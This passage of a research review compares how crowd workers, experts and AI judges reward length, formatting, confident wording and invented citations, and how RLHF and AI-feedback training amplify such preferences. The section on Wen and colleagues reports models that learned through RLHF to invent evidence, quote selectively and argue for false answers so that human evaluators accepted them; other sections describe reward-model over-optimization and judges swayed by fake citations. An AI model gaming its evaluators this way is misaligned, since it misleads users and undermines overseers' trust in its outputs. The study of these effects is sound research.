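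People chose the longer version only 34% of the time. Random votes cannot explain this low rate, because they would push it toward 50%. Ties cannot explain it either, because the rate matches 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, which exclude ties.

### Why people rejected longer answers

This result seems to contradict the votes on public arenas, where longer answers usually win, and Bridge's estimate that people value length more than AI judges do. The most likely explanation is that the studies measure different things. On an arena, a longer answer often contains more useful information. In the experiment, the rewriter was told to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else", which should produce mostly padding. People could value the information in long answers and still dislike padding, while a reward model might have learned to favor length itself.

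The Prolific workers also faced more requirements than arena visitors, who can vote after a quick look. They had passed a test for AI tasks, could complete at most three comparisons per study, and had to explain each choice in writing. People who have to justify their choice may be more likely to notice that the extra words add nothing.

The edits changed more than length. In the paper's example, the short answer states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer answer also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, and it uses phrases such as "muscular fortification". Some readers may have rejected the longer answer for its heavy wording rather than its length, and others may have liked the added detail.

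To check whether judges can distinguish padding from substance, Soumik also took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the longer, more complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that had favored his expanded answers could recognize a more complete one. No human annotators saw the shortened or expanded answers, so the check does not show how people's choices would compare.

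Padding matters less when one answer is clearly better, because a small bonus for length will rarely outweigh a large difference in quality. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write a good answer and a weaker one to each of a set of questions, mostly in math and science. They then lengthened one of the answers and checked whether six judges kept their verdicts. The judges did so 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 97% to almost 100% when they judged the unchanged pair twice.

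### Vagueness and uncertain edits

The vagueness test pairs broad, superficial answers with more specific ones. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. In one example, a user asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The vague answer mentions datasets, methods, evaluation and applications without explaining any of them, while the specific answer discusses how particular kinds of models changed the field. Most human raters preferred the specific answer, but a reward model chose the vague one.

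The vague and specific answers differ in information as well as style. In this example, the vague answer also arranges its points under short labels, while the specific one is in paragraphs, so a preference for structure could explain part of the result. The three human raters were the paper's own authors, chosen because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. All three agreed on 57% of the pairs, much more often than the Prolific workers did on any other feature, but they knew what the study was testing.

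There is also some doubt about the structure test, because the appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but it means the instructions don't show how the less structured versions were produced.

### What the training data explains

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, the preference dataset on which all four had trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. They argue that reward models can pick up such patterns as shortcuts and then rely on them too heavily.

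The correlations fit this account. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices on the edited pairs and at +0.36 with reward models' choices. A model could learn such a preference even if the people who labeled its training data did not care about the feature itself. For example, if knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms, people may choose those answers for the knowledge while the model learns to reward the terms.

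But the evidence that reward models amplify the biases in their training data is weaker than the averages suggest. The models chose jargon in 48% of the edited pairs, less often than it won in the training data. They chose structure in 90% of edited pairs, compared with 66% in the training labels, but people also preferred it more often in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs.

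They also tried to remove the preferences by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. This made the models choose longer answers less often by 15 percentage points, answers with jargon by 26 and vague answers by 30. Average performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

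This shows that preference data can change how strongly a reward model favors these features, but it doesn't show that the original Skywork labels caused the preference. After retraining, the models chose longer answers at a rate closer to people's, but their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The models may have learned to choose long answers less often without learning which long answers people disliked, or noise in the human verdicts could be hiding an improvement.

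Other work, including *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had already found that reward models and AI judges favor lists and emoji. That paper also studied what happens when developers train on these preferences.

### Invented sources and hidden errors

Presentation can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding made-up citations to answers. These citations add no evidence, so they should not change the verdict. In one example, a short calculation ends with a reference to page 45 of a nonexistent book, *Understanding Basic Arithmetic*.

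Adding an invented citation to an answer often changed the judge's verdict. ChatGPT kept its original verdict in 66% of cases after the edit, compared with 91% when it judged unchanged answers twice. GPT-4o kept 79%, compared with 93%. GPT-4 Turbo was almost unaffected, at 85% and 86%. The citation test used 150 pairs and the repeat test used a larger set from the same sources, so small differences mean little. A changed verdict could go against the answer with the citation, but Ye and colleagues found that the judges' explanations openly favored cited answers. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses.

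Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, had earlier found that fabricated citations could make AI judges less accurate. They also tested human judges and found both groups vulnerable to misleading edits, to varying degrees. So trusting a fake reference is not necessarily a weakness peculiar to AI. Few crowd workers would look up a cited book before voting, and a real reference is useful information.

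### Confident wording and human raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the main human evidence on confidence. The researchers had five chat models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under several hidden instructions. One instruction was to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked each answer for errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers to estimate how many errors there really were.

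The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd missed most of the errors in the assertive answers. The two groups also ranked the three versions in opposite orders, with the researchers finding the most errors in the assertive answers and the crowd finding the fewest there. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the user's request. The crowd marked 8.5% of the cautious answers and 2.6% of the assertive ones for this problem, while the researchers marked 14.6% and 19.3%.

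The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd found more. Assertive answers may have contained subtler errors, which would be harder to notice in any tone. The researchers' figures are also less reliable because their 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, about 60 answers each, and they knew what they were testing.

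The crowd workers may have had too little time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. A rater who cannot check every claim in that time has to judge accuracy by something easier to assess, such as a confident tone.

Another part of the study supports this explanation. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factually accurate than usual, yet workers marked them as having more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of specific qualities.

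Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, which came from separate groups of workers. But people may perceive good answers as more assertive, so the correlation alone does not show that assertiveness raises quality scores. The cautious instruction lowered quality scores, partly because it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The figures in the table above exclude refusals, so they are better evidence about tone than the quality scores.

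Length can have a similar effect on trust. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is compatible with the Prolific workers' dislike of padded answers. Readers may take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge unless they see the short version beside it and can tell that the extra words add little.

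### Hedged wording and AI judges

AI judges penalize answers that express uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests how judges respond to epistemic markers, phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" that indicate how sure a speaker is. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with such markers, especially markers of uncertainty, both when they graded single answers and when they compared two.

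A general bias against epistemic markers suggests that judges favor "The capital is Canberra" over "I'm certain that the capital is Canberra", whereas a judge that simply preferred confidence should favor the second. If so, a developer might gain more by removing hedges from a model's answers than by adding claims of certainty.

Emotional tone had a similar effect. When Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts. Judges usually became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse one was, so they seem to prefer neutral wording. Cheerfulness had the least effect and fear the most. Arena's voters, by contrast, slightly favored very positive answers, but they were voting on different answers.

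Crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive answers, and AI judges marked down hedged ones, so both appear to favor confident models. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because none of these experiments had people and AI judges rate the same answers with only the expressed confidence changed. The human study also measured mostly whether raters noticed errors, while the AI study measured how phrases of certainty and uncertainty affected a judge's verdict.

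A direct comparison would need people and AI judges to rate correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, each in a plain, a hedged and an assertive version. Someone who wants a clear answer may reasonably be annoyed by "I'm not sure" before a correct one. Including incorrect answers is essential because the same words are a useful warning there, and an evaluator who penalizes them rewards the model for not expressing uncertainty.

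## Expert annotators compared with crowds and AI judges

Because crowd workers miss many factual errors, especially in confidently worded answers, experts should be a better standard for testing AI judges. Available studies suggest that experts penalize serious errors more than crowds do but still tend to prefer longer answers. Whether AI judges rate answers more like experts or crowds depends on the type of flaw.

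### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and AI judges compare answers containing known flaws. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six had the same variations but were about 50 words long. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Wu and Aji checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

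Pairing all the versions in both orders produced 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude 1 and 377 Mechanical Turk workers judged them. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each verdict. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, with every version starting at 1,000. The table shows how many points lower each flawed version was rated than the correct 100-word answer.

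| Flaw | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Bad grammar | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The ratings are best compared within a column, because more decisive evaluators spread them further apart. GPT-4's ratings ranged from 582 to 1482, and the crowd's from 921 to 1091.

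Wu and Aji conclude that evaluators rate factual errors more favorably than brevity or bad grammar. This describes the crowd well, since several major errors lowered an answer's score only about half as much as being short did. GPT-4 also rated a full-length answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, and rated answers with major errors above those with bad grammar. In some individual comparisons, it chose an answer with major errors over a short correct one after identifying the errors.

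The experts were a partial exception. Major errors lowered their ratings twice as much as brevity did and five times as much as bad grammar. But they too rated a full-length answer with one minor error above a short correct one.

The AI judges were closer to the experts in how they weighed major errors against brevity, but closer to the crowd in penalizing bad grammar more than major errors. Across all 12 versions, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the crowd's and 0.79 with the experts', and Claude's had correlations of 0.93 and 0.83. These differences are too small to show that AI judges resemble crowds more than experts, particularly because each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons.

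On individual verdicts, the AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude, agreed with each other more closely than any other pair did. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.51. Every other pairing, including crowd workers with experts, had a kappa between 0.08 and 0.14.

These results help interpret the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, which had no human verdicts and in which the penalty for compressing an answer was almost five times the penalty for a factual error. In these results, the experts and Claude penalized brevity about five times as much as one minor error, GPT-4 six times as much and the crowd seven times as much. The errors in the two studies differ in seriousness, but penalizing brevity several times more than a single error is not necessarily a bias peculiar to AI.

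Part of the penalty for short answers is also reasonable, since the instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. Wu and Aji counted how often each group chose the longer answer and found that the experts did so least often and GPT-4 most often.

### Scoring accuracy on its own

To keep style from outweighing errors, Wu and Aji asked evaluators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and calculated a rating for each. This made GPT-4 much better at penalizing errors. When it gave a single overall verdict, the full-length answer with several minor errors was rated 1206 and the short correct answer 1096. On accuracy alone, the short correct answer led by 1158 to 993.

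Asking crowd workers for separate scores did not help. On accuracy, they rated the short correct answer at 963 and the short answer with several major errors at 955, almost the same. The likely reason is that the workers hadn't noticed the errors, whereas GPT-4 had noticed many of them but given them too little weight. A separate question about accuracy can correct that weighting, but it doesn't help judges who missed the errors.

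GPT-4 judged the three qualities in separate requests, while people rated all three on one screen. A worker's general impression of an answer could therefore have influenced all three ratings, as Hosking and colleagues suspected in their study of confident wording.

When judging helpfulness, experts favored longer answers more strongly than the crowd did, so careless reading alone does not explain their preference.

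### The 2023 claim that AI judges match people

Much of the early confidence in AI judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 people they called "expert-level" labelers, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each labeler judged at least 20 questions with follow-ups, on subjects ranging from writing to coding. Labelers could skip up to five questions, and for some questions, such as those in math, they could see a reference solution.

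The table shows how often two evaluators agreed on the answers to the opening questions. The row for Arena voters uses a separate set of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

| Evaluators | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 87% | 64% |
| Chance | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, but this does not make it better than an expert. Suppose each expert independently sides with the group's usual view 89% of the time. Two experts will then agree in about 0.89² + 0.11², or 80%, of cases. A judge that sides with the usual view 94% of the time will agree with an individual expert about 84% of the time, because it departs from that view less often than a second expert would. Its higher agreement comes from following the usual view more consistently,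 and that view can be mistaken.

Many of the comparisons were also easy. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chatbot training and rarely won. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The lower figure matters more for a leaderboard that has to separate models of similar strength.

The labelers did not work entirely independently of GPT-4. When a labeler disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed the model's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Seeing these judgments could have influenced their votes on later questions.

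The labelers received instructions that resembled GPT-4's prompt and included a rule against letting length affect their choice. Arena gives its voters no such rule, so even perfect agreement between GPT-4 and these labelers would be weak evidence of whether ordinary voters and AI judges reward length equally.

### How agreement can hide a shared bias

Another test by Zheng and colleagues shows that a judge can have a strong length bias and still agree with human voters often. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list before the original. Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Yet when ties were left out, Claude agreed with Arena voters 84% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%, almost as often as GPT-4. This is possible because most real pairs of answers differ in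 more than padding.

People and an AI judge can be biased in the same way. Suppose two equally good models answer the same 100 prompts. Each gives the clearly better answer on 40, and on the other 20 the answers are equally good but model A's is longer. If people and the AI judge both choose the better answer when there is one and the longer answer when quality is equal, they agree on all 100 prompts and both give A a 60% win rate.

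On average, an unbiased judge that picks at random on the 20 equal pairs would give A the correct win rate of 50% but agree with people on only 90 of the 100 prompts. Choosing the judge that agrees most often with people would therefore mean choosing the biased one.

### Agreement with experts and non-experts

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and AI judges may agree because they have similar biases. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets of human judgments covering more than 70,000 items, from translations to chatbot replies. They gave 11 models essentially the same instructions as the human raters had received.

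On tasks with graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria.

Another explanation is that experts and non-experts mostly rated different material. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those of non-experts on how plausible a reply was in a phone conversation, and 0.22 with those of experts on English–German translations. Translations may be harder for a model to judge.

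DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, has both expert and crowd ratings. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd, so it agreed with both groups less often than expected by chance, and by a similar margin. These results give no sign that GPT-4o was closer to the crowd, but one unusual dataset isn't enough to be sure. Unlike leaderboards, JUDGE-BENCH also doesn't involve choosing between two answers.

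### Arenas for scientists and clinicians

Specialist arenas let people vote on answers to questions from their own field. SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes.

Length had a coefficient of 0.141 in SciArena's regression, compared with about 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower coefficient as a sign of reduced length bias. If the two sites standardize length in the same way, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong opponent from 50% to 53.5% on SciArena and to 56% on Chatbot Arena.

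Researchers may care less about length, but the answers they compare may also vary less in length. In each SciArena comparison, both models receive the same 30 passages from papers and write long answers with citations. If those answers are usually similar in length, one standard deviation is a smaller difference in length than on Chatbot Arena, so the coefficient would be smaller even if both groups of voters had the same taste. SciArena also removes markdown, so its votes can't show whether researchers favor formatting.

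The citation results are stronger evidence that specialists judge more than appearance. An AI model classified each citation by whether it supported the text. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones had −0.154. On Search Arena, a similar site for models with web search, the coefficients were 0.29 and 0.27, so voters there seem to have rewarded citations whether or not they supported the answer.

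AI judges did poorly on SciArena's comparisons. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the human choice in 65.1% of 2,000 pairs, and Llama 4 Maverick matched it in 57.5%. In a separate sample of 400 pairs, a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the original expert 82% of the time. On MT-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with experts at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. SciArena's questions need more specialized knowledge, and its competing models are probably closer in quality. The accuracy figures don't show whether style caused the judges' mistakes.

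*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site of the same name for clinicians. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. The next table gives the style coefficients per standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
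| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |

The answers clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. The effect of length was no longer statistically significant once the regression accounted for the models and the other features. But the interval for the length coefficient includes both zero and Chatbot Arena's value of about 0.25, so the data do not show that clinicians care less about length than other voters.

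The large estimate for bold text implies that a one-standard-deviation advantage raises the chance of winning an even match to 65%. Maia Polo and colleagues found that AI judges favored bold text more than Arena's voters did, and the clinicians' votes suggest that some experts may like it too.

The opposite signs for bold text and lists warrant caution because the two often appear together. Wu and colleagues may have added to this overlap by counting every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item. A bold phrase in markdown ends with two asterisks, so a literal count would include many bold phrases. It would also leave out numbered lists.

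Style control changed MedArena's ranking only slightly, and the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.96. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 but stayed near the bottom. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their votes. About a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Clinicians may have taken accuracy for granted when both answers were correct, but Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive wrong answers could still win too often.

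In November 2025, Arena also launched an expert category that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this category with general prompts using data from December 2025. Its rankings are style-controlled, so they do not show how much expert users rewarded length or formatting.

### Expert reviews of crowd votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward length, formatting and confidence over accuracy. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI sells human annotation, so it benefits if customers distrust volunteer votes.

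The example shows that voters can miss an obvious error, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge AI does not say how it selected the votes or who reviewed them. Even MT-Bench's experts disagreed with each other 37% of the time when they could call a tie. Without ties, 52% disagreement would mean that the votes predicted the reviewers' choices no better than coin flips. That is difficult to reconcile with the correlation between Arena's rankings and tests with known answers, unless the sample was unusual or many disagreements involved ties.

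SciArena's review of its community votes was much more favorable. Three of its developers read 150 votes and felt able to judge 133. They considered 74% of those clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. However, they were assessing their own platform, and they called a vote wrong only if they expected most reviewers to disagree with it.

### Knowledge, time and instructions

Expertise may not be the main reason experts and crowds differ. Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could answer, so their experts' advantage in spotting errors may have come from education or care rather than specialist knowledge. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, online workers without special expertise mostly rejected padded answers when they had to explain their choices in writing.

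Experts can also work quickly. MT-Bench's pay rates imply that labelers spent less than two minutes on each question and its follow-up. On MedArena, the median time per vote was 55 seconds, and the mean was 2.5 minutes because some clinicians took much longer. A clinician working that quickly may notice a wrong dose but not have time to check a citation.

Individual experts are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between two SciArena experts ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When experts reviewed their own votes at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences in what experts value, which more careful reading would not remove.

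Experts, crowds and AI judges need to judge the same questions and answers. Otherwise, differences in the material could be mistaken for effects of expertise. In MultiPref, a dataset by Miranda and colleagues, ordinary raters, experts and GPT-4 labeled the same pairs of answers. Fitting the same style regression to each group's labels would show which group gives length and formatting the most weight. Testing whether that weight is a bias would require answers that differ only in style.

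## Training models on human and on AI preferences

Developers use preferences to train chat models as well as to rank them, and training can turn a slight preference for length or formatting into a large change in how a model writes. Researchers can compare the effects of human and AI preferences fairly directly by training the same model twice with the same method, once on people's choices and once on an AI judge's. Any difference in style should then come from the source of the preferences. DPO training on AI feedback made TÜLU 2's answers about 40% longer, but it's hard to know how much of that was specific to AI feedback without knowing what human choices would have done to the same model.

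### The reward model in the middle

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rarely judge the answers a model writes during training, because there are far too many. The usual process has three steps:

1. People choose between pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, which plays the same role as a model's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula.
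3. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise its scores.

A common algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes

reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how much the model's output has changed, and λ sets the penalty for that change. A small λ lets training change the output more to reach a high score.

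With AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the people in the first step. Developers usually keep the reward model, although some have the judge score the new answers directly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what a developer wants, what human raters approve of and what the reward model scores highly. Raters working quickly can misjudge quality, and the reward model only approximates their judgments. If a model's answers get longer after RLHF on human labels, the raters may have liked length, or the reward model may have overestimated how much they liked it, so human taste is not necessarily the cause.

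### How a slight preference for length grows

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small open model, Llama 7B, on three preference datasets and measured the role of length at each step. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has no raters, because a model wrote both answers in each pair and was told to make one worse.

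| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

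WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If length and reward are roughly normally distributed, that correlation means the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time. Careless votes, rather than exaggeration by the model, explain part of this difference, because they pull the human figure toward 50%, while a reward model averages over thousands of votes. But even if chance had reversed a quarter of the votes, careful raters would have preferred the longer answer only about 61% of the time.

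The likely reason is that length was easy for the reward model to learn and little else was. The model predicted 61.5% of human choices correctly, six points better than always picking the longer answer. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. In most of its confident mistakes, it had chosen the longer answer and people had not.

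The 2% figure is rough, since few length bands contained many answers from both before and after training. With a larger λ, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

A reward model can learn more from human preferences than to favor length. On Stack, balancing the data removed the correlation with length almost entirely, and accuracy fell from 70% to 62% but stayed well above chance. The chat model trained this way wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, which uses no human or AI rater, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so a reward model can evidently learn to strongly favor length without a rater.

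Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. AI models judged these comparisons, so the test can't show whether people would have had similar preferences. The judges didn't simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers.

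### Human approval without better answers

The experiments by Wen and colleagues, which used human preferences, are the closest training evidence on confident and persuasive answers. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two possible answers to each question about a long passage and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on Arena votes. Evaluators hired online then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

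After the model was trained, the evaluators accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more accurate. When it was wrong, they accepted its answer 70% of the time, up from 47%. A second version used judgments that people had made, without a time limit, of arguments about the same kind of question. The evaluators again became easier to mislead, and they were wrong about 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than guessing.

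The trained models had learned to invent evidence, quote selectively and build consistent arguments for false answers. These changes affected the content of the arguments as well as their style. The results show that optimizing for human preferences can raise human approval without improving the answers, even when no AI judge supplies the labels. Wen and colleagues did not train a version on AI preferences, so their results can't show whether human or AI preferences make a model more misleading.

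### AlpacaFarm's matched comparison

In 2023, *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, compared training on human preferences with training on simulated ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on example answers and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. They then collected one set of preferences from 16 crowd workers and another from 13 simulated annotators, which were GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with different prompts. They also reversed a quarter of the simulated choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

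The table shows the average length, in characters, of the resulting answers. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In expert iteration, the model then trains on the picked answers.

| Method | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 278 | 278 |
| Best of 4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best of 16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 | 680 | 705 |
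| Expert iteration, best of 4 | 422 | 407 |
| Expert iteration, best of 128 | 525 | 528 |

Human and AI preferences lengthened the answers by almost the same amount. Best-of-n gives the cleanest comparison because it doesn't train the chat model further. After 80 steps of PPO, answers were 624 characters long with human labels and 863 with simulated ones, but λ was ten times smaller for the simulated labels, so the model trained on them could change more.

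The match is partly by design, because Dubois and colleagues wanted their simulated annotators to have human-like stylistic preferences. They found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. The result shows that training on AI preferences increases length about as much as training on human preferences when the AI favors longer answers about as often as people do. A judge such as Llama 3 70B, which chose the longer answer in 79% of AlpacaEval's pairs, might have produced a larger increase.

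Both kinds of training also produced longer answers that were wrong. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited the German people in one sentence. The model trained on human labels wrote a paragraph that said Otto von Bismarck was mayor of the city. The model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium".

The sources differed more in what the extra text was worth. Below are win rates against text-davinci-003 for models trained with PPO.

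| Trained on | Judged by simulated annotators | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences (starting model) | 37% | 44% |
| Simulated labels | 47% | 43% |
| Labels from one GPT-4 judge | – | 50% |
| Human labels | – | 55% |

The model trained on simulated labels gained ten points when simulated annotators judged it and none when people did. Its answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's, but people evidently didn't prefer them overall. This is good evidence that a model's score can be inflated with one kind of judge and not another. AI feedback doesn't always fail with people, though, since the model trained on GPT-4's labels gained six points with them.

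The human-trained model had an advantage in the last column because the same small pool of workers supplied its labels and judged its answers. Length may also have helped it. People gave it a win rate of 55%, compared with 53% for ChatGPT, which would be surprising for such a small model on merit alone. Dubois and colleagues point out that they had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

### Why noisy labels limit optimization

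AlpacaFarm also tested how far a developer can optimize against each kind of preference. As training or sampling raised the reward model's scores, the win rate with people first rose and then fell. This over-optimization occurred with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones. With labels from a single GPT-4 judge, however, the win rate kept improving.

Dubois and colleagues traced most of the difference to noise. The crowd workers were far less consistent than the GPT-4 judge, whose repeated labels differed only 10% of the time. When the researchers reversed a quarter of GPT-4's labels, over-optimization appeared there too.

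People evaluated the models trained on human labels, and GPT-4 evaluated those trained on GPT-4's labels, so the test measured how closely each reward model matched the source of its labels. The absence of over-optimization therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4's labels were better. A reward model can closely match a consistent judge, including the judge's biases. If GPT-4 overvalues lists, the win rate of a model that produces more and more of them can keep rising when GPT-4 is the judge, and the developer sees no drop that would be a reason to stop.

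### Equal results in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on human and on AI preferences, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They had the large version of PaLM 2 label the same pairs as existing datasets of human choices, then trained the smallest version on each set of labels. People then judged the trained models' answers. The adjusted win rates are estimates for answers of equal length, like AlpacaEval's length-controlled rates.

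| Comparison | Summaries | Length-adjusted | Helpful replies | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs. starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Summaries grew from 132 characters to 164 after training on AI labels from PaLM 2, and to 161 after training on human labels. Adjusting for length removed 12 points from both win rates, more than half of each model's lead over the starting model. For helpful replies, the adjustment removed only two or three points. On both tasks, length accounted for about as much of the gain with AI labels as with human ones.

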